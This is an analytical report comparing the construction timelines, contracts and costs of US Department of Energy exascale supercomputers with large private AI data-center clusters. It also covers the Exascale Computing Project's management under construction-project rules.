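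Each node is a blade, a thin server weighing over 70 pounds, and each cabinet holds 64 of them. According to Intel's *Aurora Supercomputer Blade Installation Complete*, crews installed the last blade in June 2023, and selected research teams then moved from a small test machine to Aurora to look for faults.

### Speed tests and opening

The Next Platform expected Aurora to reach between 1.31 and 1.41 exaflops in the TOP500 test of November 2023 and take first place. Argonne ran the test on about half the machine, which scored 585 petaflops and came second to Frontier, as Tom's Hardware reported in *AMD-Powered Frontier Remains Fastest Supercomputer in the World*. In May 2024 Aurora reached 1.012 exaflops with 87% of its nodes, just above the one exaflop of sustained speed that the 2019 deal had called for but well below what people had expected from the peak figure. It drew 38.7 megawatts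 during the run, compared with 21.1 megawatts for Frontier's first exascale run.

Argonne opened Aurora to users early in 2025 and held a ribbon-cutting that July, described in Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne and partners celebrate Aurora supercomputer’s impact on science*. At the time, the department's three exascale machines held the top three places on the TOP500 list, and Aurora was the slowest of them, though it had been planned as the first.

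| | Plan of 2015 | Plans of 2017–2019 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request or decision to build | joint request | by September 2017, without new bids | |
| Contract announced | April 2015 | March 2019 | |
| First hardware delivered | 2018 | early 2021 | by October 2021 |
| First full-system run | | | May 2024 (87% of nodes) |
| Opening to users | 2018 | after acceptance in early 2022 | early 2025 |
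| Peak speed (64-bit) | 180 petaflops | over 1 exaflop | 2.007 exaflops |
| Price | $200 million, with Theta | over $500 million | disputed |

Aurora took at least 31 months to get from its first cabinets to its exascale run, compared with eight months at Frontier, because Aurora's cabinets arrived long before its chips.

### Who paid for the delay

On its *INTC Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), Intel forecast a one-time charge in its federal business. It expected a gross margin of about 53.5% with the charge and 55% without it, on quarterly revenue of $18.3 billion, which implies a charge of around $275 million. The final charge was higher, at $333 million in 2021, on a federal contract that had brought in $71 million of revenue, according to Intel's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Intel did not name the contract there, but Gelsinger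 had already discussed the write-off as part of the Aurora project.

It is less clear what the charge meant for the department. Ryan Smith (2022), in *Intel Reports Q4 2021 and FY 2021 Earnings*, interpreted it as a penalty for late delivery, in effect a partial refund. The Next Platform similarly suspected that Argonne had ended up paying about $200 million for a $500 million machine. Both inferred this from Intel's accounts. Gelsinger said that changes to the schedule and specifications had triggered the charge under accounting rules, and that Intel would probably reverse part of it in 2022 as it made more working chips.

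A company also records a charge of this kind when it expects a contract to cost more than the customer will pay. In that case, the department could have paid the full $500 million while Intel absorbed the cost of low yields and extra nodes. That would fit a fixed-price contract, because under a cost-reimbursement contract the department would have paid the overrun and Intel would have had little to write off. Taxpayers avoided a bill of up to $333 million under either explanation, but the price itself fell only if the charge reflected a refund.

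Even at full price, Aurora cost only about $7,800 per GPU with everything included, compared with $11,200 per accelerator for El Capitan's hardware. Higher electricity costs offset some of that saving. At $1 million per megawatt per year, Aurora costs about $18 million a year more to power than Frontier, or $88 million over five years, for roughly the same measured speed. The public also paid for the engineering contract, Polaris, and the staff who prepared for a machine that kept changing.

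Researchers lost less computing from the first order than the six-year delay suggests. The 180-petaflop machine would have provided about 1,080 petaflop-years at peak speed from the end of 2018 to the end of 2024. The finished Aurora can do that much in six and a half months. Its design also suits AI better than the old one, an unplanned benefit of the delay.

The second delay hurt them more, because they waited three extra years for a machine about as fast in practice as the one due in early 2022. If $500 million buys five years of use, those three years were worth $300 million at the contract price, about as much as the largest estimate of the taxpayer's saving. This is a rough comparison. Argonne can run Aurora for longer to make up some of the time, but computing in 2029 will be worth much less than the same computing in 2022. Some users could turn to Frontier after April 2023, though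 they had to compete for time on it and adapt their programs to AMD's chips.

The contract seems to have protected the department's budget fairly well but its schedule hardly at all. That may be tolerable for a simulation laboratory. It would be worse for a government trying to keep up with private AI companies, because on Epoch AI's trend the largest private site grows about 35-fold in three years, and no plausible penalty payment would make up for falling that far behind.

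### An unbuilt chip and a chip in production

Rick Stevens, who led Argonne's computing work, argued in 2019 that laboratories had to take risks on technology like Ponte Vecchio to advance computing. The department also benefits when several companies can supply it, and a company may not develop a new kind of processor without a large early customer. These are good reasons for a research agency to accept some failures, but much weaker ones for an agency whose purpose is to have a working AI cluster by a certain date.

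A buyer of chips already in production can run its own training programs on them before signing. It knows their speed, power draw and failure rate, and software for them already exists. In 2015 and again in 2019, Argonne had only projections, and it learned the real speed of its GPUs only after Intel had delivered most of the machine. The usual supply problem with an existing chip is getting enough of them on time. That can be serious, but a buyer who has received 80,000 of 100,000 accelerators can start training on those, while Argonne could not use its cabinets until Ponte Vecchio existed.

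The contract's structure made the problem worse because Argonne's prime contractor was Intel, the chip maker, which had little reason to replace its own product with AMD's or Nvidia's. Replacing Intel would have meant replacing the contractor, the processor and much of the software together. Livermore's contractor for El Capitan was a system builder, so the lab could leave the choice of chip open. A buyer that wants an unbuilt chip could reduce this risk by signing with a system builder, naming a second chip in advance and setting a date on which it may switch.

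The risk continues after delivery, because scientists who rewrite their programs for a chip with no successor may have to rewrite them again for the next machine. Intel cancelled Rialto Bridge, the planned successor to Ponte Vecchio, before Aurora was complete. The Next Platform (2023) described Argonne as "burned three times", because IBM had ended the BlueGene line that the laboratory relied on, and Intel had then dropped Knights Hill and delivered its replacement years late. A chip with many commercial customers is safer, because the vendor has its own reasons to keep the line going.

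A cluster built from existing chips will be closer to obsolete when it opens, so the time between delivery and opening matters more. Proven chips would shorten that time only partly. Frontier opened nearly 18 months after its last cabinet arrived, and Aurora took slightly longer after its last blade. New chips caused some of that delay, but so did networks, storage and the number of parts, which a cluster of 100,000 ordinary GPUs would also have.

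## The Exascale Computing Project: software run under construction-project rules

While vendors were building Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora, the Department of Energy was paying about 1,000 people to prepare software for them. The Exascale Computing Project ran from 2016 to 2024 and cost about $1.8 billion, roughly as much as the contracts for all three machines. The department managed it under Order 413.3B, its rules for large construction projects. Computer purchases follow an adapted version of these rules, according to the department's *FY 2023 Congressional Budget Justification* (2022). A $5 billion federal AI cluster would therefore probably be subject to them too.

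### What the project paid for

Scientists on the project rewrote about two dozen applications (programs for particular problems, such as wind farm design or reactor modeling) to run on GPUs. Other teams developed some 70 shared products, including math libraries, compilers and data-compression tools. The project also paid for vendor research through a program called PathForward. *Exascale Computing Project*, by former project leader Kothe (2025), reports that the department put more than $280 million into work at Intel, AMD, Nvidia, IBM, HPE and Cray. The companies paid 40 to 50% of the cost. Some of the results, such as AMD's node design and Cray's Slingshot network, went into the exascale machines.

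The project's last director, Diachin (2024), in *DOE Exascale Computing Project*, put the total budget at $1,812.3 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, contributed $486 million of this. The rest came from the department's Office of Science, which divided its share as follows:

| Office of Science share | Budget | Portion |
|---|---|---|
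| Applications | $568 million | 43% |
| Shared software | $347 million | 26% |
| Hardware research and partnerships | $321 million | 24% |
| Planning and project management | $90 million | 7% |

None of this money bought the machines. The department's first request, for fiscal year 2017, covered both research and computer purchases, but a formal change in March 2018 moved the purchases to the laboratories' facility budgets.

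Heroux (2023), who led the work on shared libraries and tools, reports in *Scalable Delivery of Scalable Libraries and Tools* that about 250 of the project's 1,000 staff worked on them. The staff came from 15 of the department's laboratories and from dozens of universities and companies (Diachin, 2023). A cluster of Nvidia GPUs for AI training would need much less of this work, because standard tools such as PyTorch already run on those GPUs.

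### The five critical decisions

Under Order 413.3B, a project goes through five approvals called critical decisions, and officials commit more resources at each. The approval of the performance baseline matters most for judging the project later, because it fixes what the project will deliver, when and at what cost. The Department of Energy replaced the order with Order 413.3C in August 2026 but kept the five decisions. Its *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026) defines them.

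| Critical decision | What officials approve | Date for this project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mission need: the department lacks a capability that it requires | 28 July 2016 |
| 1 | The chosen solution and a cost range | 3 January 2017 |
| 2 | The performance baseline | 25 February 2020 |
| 3 | The start of construction or other main work | 3 January 2017 for early purchases, 25 February 2020 for the rest |
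| 4 | Completion or the start of operations | final review passed on 17 April 2024 |

The statement of need must not name a particular machine or design, so that planners can still compare alternatives. If the top of the cost range grows by more than half before the baseline, planners must reconsider their choice. Estimators from outside the project's chain of command check the figures. For projects of $1 billion or more, the deputy secretary must approve each decision or delegate the approval. Managers also hold a contingency, a reserve of money and time for problems. In May 2016, two months before the project's first decision, the Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2016) tightened the outside checks by adding a risk committee and requiring independent cost estimates before decisions 2 and 3 on large construction projects.

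The department combined decision 1 with approval for early purchases, so researchers and vendors could begin in January 2017. If it had applied the sequence strictly, most of the work could not have started until 2020. By September 2019 the Office of Science had spent $481 million, over a third of its share, without an approved baseline. Its estimate of that share rose by 15%, from $1,154 million in the 2018 budget request to $1,326 million in the 2021 request, and then stayed there. The early start gave the managers three years' experience of the work before they had to commit to a total cost.

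### Milestones and targets for software

The software teams planned in stages because they could not plan their work years ahead as a builder would. When they started, the machsine designs were still changing and Aurora was not going to have GPUs. Each product's plan began as one short paragraph for each year of the project. A few months before each fiscal year, the product's team turned that year's paragraph into four to six activities with budgets and dates. It added staffing and completion criteria only a few weeks before each activity. The teams completed 1,700 milestones this way in six years. Changes outside the yearly planning needed a formal request, and managers approved 366 of these across the whole project after the baseline.

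Managers tracked progress with earned value, a standard method in construction. A team earns the planned cost of each task when it finishes the task. Dividing the earned value by actual spending gives a cost index, and dividing it by the planned cost of all work due so far gives a schedule index. A cost index below 1 means the team is over budget, and a schedule index below 1 means it is late.

Heroux found the monthly scores useful for spotting teams that had lost key staff or needed more money. Most teams scored close to 1 throughout, partly because their main cost was salaries, which hardly vary. A team could also trim a loosely described feature and still count it as finished. The project's final scores of 1.02 for cost and 1.00 for schedule are therefore weaker evidence of good performance than the same scores would be for a building.

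The department also set four performance targets, each with a minimum that the project had to reach before it could close. The speed target covered WarpX, a program that simulates particle accelerators. Its developers had to raise its figure of merit, a score for how much useful simulation it completes in a given time, to at least 50 times that of a 2016 calculation. On Frontier they raised it more than 500-fold. For each such result, the team wrote up the run, outside experts reviewed it, and the federal project director approved it, which took 4 to 13 weeks in all.

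Much of WarpX's gain came from the machine. The laboratories had asked for computers to run their programs at least 50 times as fast as the old ones, so a program that used Frontier about as efficiently as it had used earlier machines would have come close to the target. The remaining factor of ten presumably came from better algorithms and code, including AMReX, a shared library that concentrates computation where a simulation needs the most detail.

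### Results

Kothe gives the final results:

| Target | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 applications improve at least 50-fold | 6 | 10 |
| 14 other applications solve a problem that needs an exascale machine | 7 | 12 |
| Users adopt new features of the shared software | 34 of 68 points | 63.5 points |
| Vendors complete their research milestones | 214 of 267 | 267 |

The minimums were low enough that the project could have failed with nearly half of its applications and still closed successfully, but the results were far better. The 50-fold speed target proved easy for most of the nine applications that had met it by February 2024. Their gains ranged from 70-fold to 3,467-fold, with a median of 334-fold.

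The Department of Energy's *FY 2025 Congressional Justification* (2024) described the project as under budget and ahead of schedule. The budget claim is correct, because about $59 million remained in contingency and savings early in 2024, and by April only $4 million of costs were still to come. The project was ahead of schedule only when measured against its final deadline, which included spare time. Because the machines were late, managers had extended the technical work twice, by three months each time, at a total cost of $58 million.

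It also helped that the machines were outside the baseline, because the project would have missed its deadline if the baseline had included a finished Aurora. The teams did not get access to all of Aurora until November 2023, a month before their technical work ended, and *Aurora* (2025) reports that only a few measured their performance on it. The Office of Science applications met their targets on Frontier instead.

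The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the project in a September 2021 report on national computing strategy. GAO's *High-Performance Computing* (2021) found that the department had obligated $2.2 billion for exascale work, including the machines, by the end of fiscal year 2020, and that vendors had met 80% of their milestones. Its two recommendations were for the White House science office and concerned the national strategy. An April report with the same main title, GAO's *High-Performance Computing* (2021), was more critical of the department's buying, finding that the nuclear security agency had not fully followed its own policy on comparing alternatives when it bought El Capitan.

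### What the rules cost

Kothe estimates that unnecessary parts of Order 413.3B used up about 10% of the project's money and time, or about $180 million and eight months. Preparing for each review took up nearly all of the leaders' time for two or three months. Heroux found the formal evidence for the software target expensive to produce. Diachin reports that the burden was heavy early on, while teams were still working out how to apply construction rules to research.

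The project's status also helped its funding. Congress and the White House budget office like projects with measurable results, Kothe argues, and the stable funding made a great difference to the application teams. The funding was also exempt from charges that normally take about 10% of such money to support laboratories' own research and small businesses. On these rough figures, the exemption roughly offset the cost of the unnecessary process.

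The reporting also helped leaders stop funding some products that kept missing milestones or seemed unlikely to find users, and direct contingency money to gaps in the software. Shared dates probably helped a good deal, because many laboratories were working on programs that depended on one another. But good managers could have done much of this without the order, and the people who credit the order with the project's success also ran the project.

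### AI and the fixed baseline

The project adapted much less well to AI. Kothe puts AI at under 5% of its spending and calls this a missed opportunity. The leaders needed six months to persuade their sponsors to start any formal AI work. They then gave eight laboratories $500,000 each and asked them to organize themselves, which led to a machine-learning center called ExaLearn. The Exascale Computing Project (2021) recorded an adoption score of 1 for ExaLearn's software, compared with 9 for AMReX.

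When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Exascale Computing Project had about a year of technical work left. Its last AI effort was a $1.8 million extension that funded four teams until March 2024. One team trained models of tungsten alloys for fusion reactors in a day, which had previously taken weeks.

The 366 approved changes show that details of the baseline could change. But the 93 changes to the project's scope totaled less than $16 million, under 1% of the budget. According to Kothe, people treated the 2016 mission statement as "Commandments". A large move into AI would have required a bigger budget and a later finish, or cuts to the promised applications. Kothe opposes such cuts even in hindsight. The rules made it hard to change direction, but the project's sponsors had also asked for simulation software, which the project delivered.

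A purchase of existing chips would be easier to fit into a baseline than seven years of software research, but officials could not wait the 38 months this project took between decisions 1 and 2. They could fix the budget, the opening date and a minimum training speed in the baseline, and choose the chip late, as Livermore did with El Capitan.

The 2026 order makes a faster schedule possible by letting officials combine critical decisions and carry out steps in parallel. They may also delegate a project of more than $300 million to a laboratory contractor if the risk is fairly low and the contractor has a good record. Any gain in speed depends on officials' willingness to use this flexibility, some of which the older order already allowed.

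### After the project

Construction funding ends when a building is finished, but software needs maintenance for as long as people use it. The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *ASCR/ECP Transition Report* (2020) recommended a permanent program to look after the shared software. It also reported that the department had put aside basic research in mathematics and computer science to pay for the project, and that staff were worried about what would follow it.

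The technical work ended in December 2023 with, in Kothe's words, "no formal next phase". Diachin reports that the lack of a coordinated plan distracted staff and led key people to leave. About half of the application teams lost more than half of their funding, and many teams dispersed. In its budget request for 2025, the Department of Energy asked for $79 million more for computing research than in 2023, an increase slightly larger than the project's funding in its last full year. That money was for a range of work, including AI and quantum computing, and did not guarantee funding for the old teams.

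The software has lasted better. The department funds the Consortium for the Advancement of Scientific Software, a group of organizations, to maintain and develop the shared products. The department's computing centers took on the products their machines need. By February 2024 the main collection, E4S, contained more than 120 products, and the Defense Department and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were also using it. The fusion company TAE Technologies adopted WarpX. Jean-Luc Vay, who leads WarpX's development at Berkeley Lab, said in connection with a 2025 award that software from the project was still evolving and was the basis of the group's current research.

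## Private AI clusters and how fast they were built

Private companies have put about 100,000 accelerators into service within 4 to 19 months of starting work on a site. Oak Ridge's Frontier, with fewer than 40,000, took five years from the request for proposals to its opening. The companies didn't have to pass critical decisions or wait for an appropriation. Some also started with advantages Oak Ridge lacked, such as a finished chip or building, so how much faster they were depends a good deal on which start date is used.

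### Colossus and its 122 days

In September 2024 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had brought a cluster of 100,000 H100s online in Memphis, Tennessee. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," Musk wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). That puts the start in early May, counting back from the announcement. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work, a new road on the site, to 24 April, 131 days before the announcement. Fortune reported that xAI had chosen the site only in June, but crews were evidently working there before then.

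xAI did not have to put up a building. It moved into a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. According to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, Musk had received quotes of 18 to 24 months for a new data center. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the draft prospectus for its share sale, similarly gives about two years as the industry benchmark for a 100-megawatt site on empty land.

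The factory came with only 15 megawatts of power, about a ninth of what the first 100,000 GPUs needed. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned utility, approved more than 100 megawatts. But the grid equipment took longer to install than the chips. Crews were still connecting a second substation in March 2025, after the site had doubled in size, and xAI used gas turbines to make up the shortfall.

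NVIDIA also gives an even shorter figure of 19 days from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training. Installing the whole cluster must have taken longer, because according to Epoch AI, 25,000 GPUs were running by 11 August, three weeks before the full 100,000. If training began around 11 August, the first rack arrived in late July and installation took about six weeks.

It is also unclear when xAI first ran a single job across its whole cluster. Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describes four halls of 25,000 GPUs each and mentions rumors that xAI did not design them to run as a single system. In February 2025 the company reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs", which could mean one large job or several smaller ones.

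xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, is the closest private match to the reference purchase. Its first phase had about 110,000 GB200 GPUs drawing 210 megawatts. SpaceX puts the build time at 91 days, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows land clearing on 28 February 2025 and a working cluster by 19 October, 233 days later. Ninety-one days before that October date is 20 July, so the company probably started counting when construction was well advanced. Here too it had bought an existing building, a warehouse of a million square feet. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate of six months from that purchase to the first 200 megawatts. Even at 233 days, this was a very fast build.

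### Abilene, New Carlisle and Mount Pleasant

Three other large sites started from cleared land and took longer. The site in Abilene, Texas, is the first in Stargate, a $500 billion building program. The developer Crusoe built the data center there, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Amazon built the New Carlisle site in Indiana for Anthropic and filled it with its own Trainium2 chips. Microsoft's Fairwater site is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, on land once intended for a Foxconn factory.

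| | Colossus 1 | Abilene | New Carlisle | Fairwater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build (first visible work) | 24 April 2024 | 31 May 2024 | 9 February 2024 | 14 July 2023 |
| Contract | — | — | — | — |
| First hardware delivered | about late July 2024 | June 2025 | — | — |
| First full-system run | possibly by February 2025 | — | — | — |
| Opening to users (first phase) | 2 September 2024 | 26 September 2025 | 23 June 2025 | 16 April 2026 |

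The dates come from the Colossus 1 record and three Epoch AI records: *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. None of the four records includes dates for the chip contracts.

Some of the opening dates are also less certain than they appear. Epoch AI treats a building as operational when it sees signs of electrical load, or a finished building with power and cooling in place. Without such evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. It estimated the June 2025 date for New Carlisle from when the roofs were finished. That date is plausible, since the head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 chips were running there, but it could be off by weeks or months.

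All of the sites kept growing after they opened.

| Site | Date | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | IT power | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 139 MW | $5.3 billion |
| | February 2025 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 278 MW | $10.5 billion |
| | July 2025 | 230,000 | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |
| Colossus 2 | October 2025 | 110,000 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
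| | April 2026 | 220,000 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| | June 2026 | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Abilene | September 2025 | 50,000 | 127,000 | 103 MW | $3.9 billion |
| | December 2025 | 100,000 | 255,000 | 206 MW | $7.8 billion |
| | May 2026 | 200,000 | 509,000 | 412 MW | $15.6 billion |
| | September 2026 | 300,000 | 764,000 | 618 MW | $23.4 billion |
| | November 2026 | 400,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |
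| New Carlisle | June 2025 | about 500,000 | 300,000 | 398 MW | $15.1 billion |
| | March 2026 | — | 686,000 | 910 MW | $34.5 billion |
| | October 2026 | — | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion |
| Fairwater | April 2026 | about 175,000 | 446,000 | 369 MW | $14.0 billion |

Fairwater's accelerator count is calculated from the ratio at Abilene, which uses similar chips. Every cost in the table works out to roughly $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch AI presumably derived the costs from power rather than from the owners' bills. The costs are useful for scale, but they cannot show whether the sites built faster cost more.

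These clusters are also fairly comparable to the reference purchase. Abilene's first 100,000 GPUs cost an estimated $7.8 billion, including the buildings, compared with $8.5 billion for the reference cluster.

### Where the speed came from

Both Colossus clusters used chips that were already on sale when work began, so xAI avoided the wait that had delayed Frontier and Aurora. Microsoft, by contrast, cleared its land eight months before Nvidia announced Blackwell, the generation of chips that now fills the building. But Nvidia was developing Blackwell for the whole market at its own risk. Microsoft could put up a suitable building in the meantime, and a late chip would have delayed its competitors too.

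Owners also order hardware before the buildings for it are ready. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, although the fitting-out of the first building was due to finish in September. The building was fully operational by the end of that month. Ordering early is risky because chips lose value in storage if they arrive too soon.

Reusing a building saves time only if it can support the servers' weight and handle their heat. In New Albany, Ohio, Meta put servers in weatherproof tents where it had no suitable building. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* shows that crews were clearing land for one group of tents around June 2025 and had finished the roof by mid-October. Amazon simplified its Indiana buildings by cooling them with outside air instead of large external chillers.

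Power is harder to arrange quickly. Abilene already had a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, which could supply its first two buildings. Many other sites generate their own electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that at least three of the program's seven US sites would use on-site gas plants, which avoid a long wait for a grid connection. According to Cleanview, Meta's first two gas plants in Ohio have 60 generating units with a combined rating of 400 megawatts. That is far more than the reference cluster needs, but Meta's contractors had to build and run a mid-sized power station to open a data center.

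Building a cluster in phases lets users start sooner. OpenAI had the first Abilene building 13 months before the last two were ready, and could train on 50,000 GPUs while crews were still roofing other halls. The Department of Energy, by contrast, accepts an exascale machine as a whole.

Finally, these companies could choose a supplier and commit the money in private. xAI did not have to publish a request for proposals before it brought in Dell and Supermicro to supply and help build the cluster. Musk could reject the 18-month quotes and look for an empty factory instead. The sums were large even for SpaceX, whose AI business made $12.7 billion in capital expenditures in 2025 and had revenue of $3.2 billion. Few agencies could get approval to spend four times a program's income on equipment that might be obsolete in five years, and a company can do so only while its investors accept it.

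The purchased building shells, existing chips and turbines explain more of the difference in speed between Memphis and the other sites than SpaceX's own account does. In its prospectus, SpaceX credits its speed to owning the whole chain of work and to a culture shared across Musk's companies. Both may well have helped, but a prospectus is a sales document, and Oracle and Amazon reached a similar scale with quite different structures.

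### The price of speed

Some of the drawbacks of building quickly were technical. Colossus 1 opened with air-cooled chillers, and in September 2025 crews began removing them to make way for permanent cooling towers. Epoch AI estimates that the site's usable capacity fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents and did not recover until November. Losing a quarter of the cluster for about seven weeks was a small loss compared with the benefit of opening a year or more early. Epoch AI also thinks that on-site gas plants probably cost more than grid power, but it does not estimate the difference.

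The AI division's losses rose from $1.56 billion in 2024 to $6.36 billion in 2025, The Decoder reports from the company's filing. According to the same filing, Anthropic, which took over all of Colossus 1's capacity in 2026 and also uses Colossus 2, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. Income on that scale might make the losses acceptable to an owner. It also makes each month of delay very expensive, so paying extra for turbines or temporary chillers is easy to justify.

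The clusters also burdened people living nearby. Epoch AI's records for Colossus 1 list a July 2025 permit for gas turbines, dated ten months after the cluster opened, and an appeal against the permit by the Southern Environmental Law Center. xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, which Epoch AI suggests may have been to get faster approval.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the Mississippi turbines under the Clean Air Act, alleging that xAI was running them without the required permits. The plaintiffs put the emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. On 30 October 2026, federal judge Debra Brown allowed the case to proceed. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*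 (2026) reports that she rejected the company's argument that the turbines count as "mobile sources" under the state's air-quality plan. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

The judge also rejected the Justice Department's attempt to stop the lawsuit, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). xAI told an appeals court that the military relies on its Grok model for targeting. So the federal government was willing to defend this way of building when a private company did it. If the plaintiffs win, it will mean that Colossus 2 was built quickly partly because xAI ran power plants before regulators had approved them. A federal agency could hardly plan to do that, so it would need to add time for permits to any schedule copied from Memphis.

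### Private delays

Fairwater is a better guide than Colossus to how long an ordinary large project takes. Microsoft took 33 months to go from clearing land to operating the first building. The building already looked complete in January 2026, three months before it opened. According to Baxtel, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described it as going live ahead of schedule, so the project was not in trouble.

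Meta's tents show that putting up a building quickly helps little if it has no power. The group that had its first roof in October 2025 still had no electricity at the end of August 2026. Drone video from that month showed no turbines running at the gas plant meant to supply it. Epoch AI expected the group to be connected by the end of November, more than 13 months after the first roof. It usually allows five months between the two steps. The first conventional building on the same campus had taken three and a half years from land clearing.

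Oracle may face a longer wait in New Mexico, where it is due to be the main tenant of Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus with a planned capacity of 2.45 gigawatts. In September 2026 it sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. Oracle wanted to be able to put off payments if the site missed its 2028 target, but it was not withdrawing from the project (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). The campus is to run on gas-powered fuel cells, and the plan for supplying the gas had already run into trouble. Oracle said the project remained on schedule, but its shares fell more than 3% on the day.

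Plans also change for reasons unrelated to construction. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts and moved the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft then took the neighboring site. Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centers, and residents opposed the Stargate site in Michigan. A company can respond by building somewhere else, but a national laboratory is tied to its own land and utility. It does, however, have fewer neighbors to persuade.

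### Private and exascale build times compared

The table shows how many months each machine took from three starting points. For the private sites, the decision date is the first visible work, which makes them look faster than they were, because executives must have chosen the site and negotiated for power and land before that. Their contract dates are unknown, so the ranges assume that each owner ordered its main chips between the start of site work and the first delivery. If an owner ordered earlier, the time from contract would be longer.

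| | Decision to use | Contract to use | First hardware to use | Accelerators | Chip on sale at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first phase | 4 | 1–4 | 1–1.5 | 100,000 | yes |
| Colossus 2, first phase | 8 | up to 8 | — | 110,000 | yes |
| New Carlisle, seven buildings | 16 | up to 16 | — | about 500,000 | no |
| Abilene, two buildings | 19 | 6–19 | 6 | 100,000 | no |
| Fairwater, first building | 33 | up to 33 | — | about 175,000 | no |
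| Frontier | 60 | 47 | 18 | 37,632 | no |
| El Capitan | 79–90 | 63–74 | 11–33 | 44,544 | no |
| Aurora, second design | about 88 | about 70 | at least 39 | 63,744 | no |

Abilene is the fairest private comparison for Frontier because its builders also started on open land and before their chips were shipping. Frontier took 41 months longer from decision to use, between 28 and 41 months longer from contract to use, and 12 months longer from first hardware to use. Most of the 41-month gap arose before any racks arrived. But Frontier took about three times as long as Abilene both before and after the first hardware arrived, so waiting for chips does not explain the whole gap.

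The end points of these build times also differ. Frontier opened after acceptance and months of repairs, whereas a private cluster counts as operational much sooner, when its owner's engineers can start work on it. That stage is closer to Frontier's first full-system run, which came eight months after the first cabinet. By that measure, Abilene's six months is only slightly faster, although its builders installed more than twice as many accelerators. Colossus 1 was still much faster, unless the end point is a single job running across the whole machine. The first possible evidence of such a job came about seven months after the first racks.

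Whether the chip exists when a project starts matters even more. Without its wait for hardware, Frontier would have taken 31 months, 12 more than Abilene and two fewer than Fairwater. This adjustment removes too much time, since existing chips also take time to arrive. The two clusters in the table that started with a chip already on sale opened in four and eight months, but both also started with an existing building, so their speed cannot be attributed to the chip alone.

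Frontier's 13 months of procurement could account for the remaining gap with Abilene. But Abilene's timeline excludes the equivalent stage. If the companies behind it spent six months negotiating before anyone cleared the land, counting those months would halve the remaining gap. Lux, which the Department of Energy ordered when its chips were already in production, is a more direct test than subtracting months from Frontier's timeline.

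## Lux, Discovery, Equinox and Solstice: the Energy Department's deals with chip makers

In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced four new machines, Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge on the 27th and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne on the 28th. Discovery was an ordinary competitive purchase. The other three were co-investment deals, in which a company pays part of the cost of a machine at a government site and receives part of its computing time. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) presented this model as a way to cut the time to set up a supercomputer "from years to months". Lux opened about a year later with just over 4,000 accelerators. No public record shows that Argonne had installed either of its machines by early December 2026.

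### Two purchases at Oak Ridge

UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, published its request for proposals for Discovery in July 2024 and gave vendors until 30 August to bid. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility wanted the machine in 2027 or early 2028 as a successor to Frontier. Unlike the facility's earlier requests, this one did not name a specific increase in speed, but the facility expected Discovery to do three to five times as much work as Frontier on benchmarks and scientific programs.

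The department named HPE as Discovery's builder 15 months after the request, close to the 13 months for Frontier's contract and the 16 for El Capitan's. Delivery is now due in 2028. Discovery will use AMD's Venice processors and MI430X accelerators, both of which were still in development when the department announced the deal. If Oak Ridge takes as long to get from first hardware to opening as it did with Frontier, users will start work between mid-2029 and mid-2030, five to six years after the request.

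Lux was much easier to build. AMD leads the project and HPE supplies the servers. The accelerator, AMD's MI355X, was already in production, and Lux has about a tenth as many accelerators as Frontier. Lux is in Oak Ridge's existing computing center and shares Orion, the storage system that had delayed Frontier's opening.

| | Lux | Discovery | Equinox | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals or decision | by 27 October 2025 | July 2024 | by 28 October 2025 | by 28 October 2025 |
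| Contract | date not published | builder announced 27 October 2025 | date not published | date not published |
| First hardware delivered | date not published | 2028 (planned) | first half of 2026 (planned) | — |
| First full-system run | by 16 November 2026 | — | — | — |
| Opening to users | October or November 2026 | 2029 or 2030 (estimate) | — | — |
| Accelerators | over 4,000 AMD MI355X | AMD MI430X | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell |

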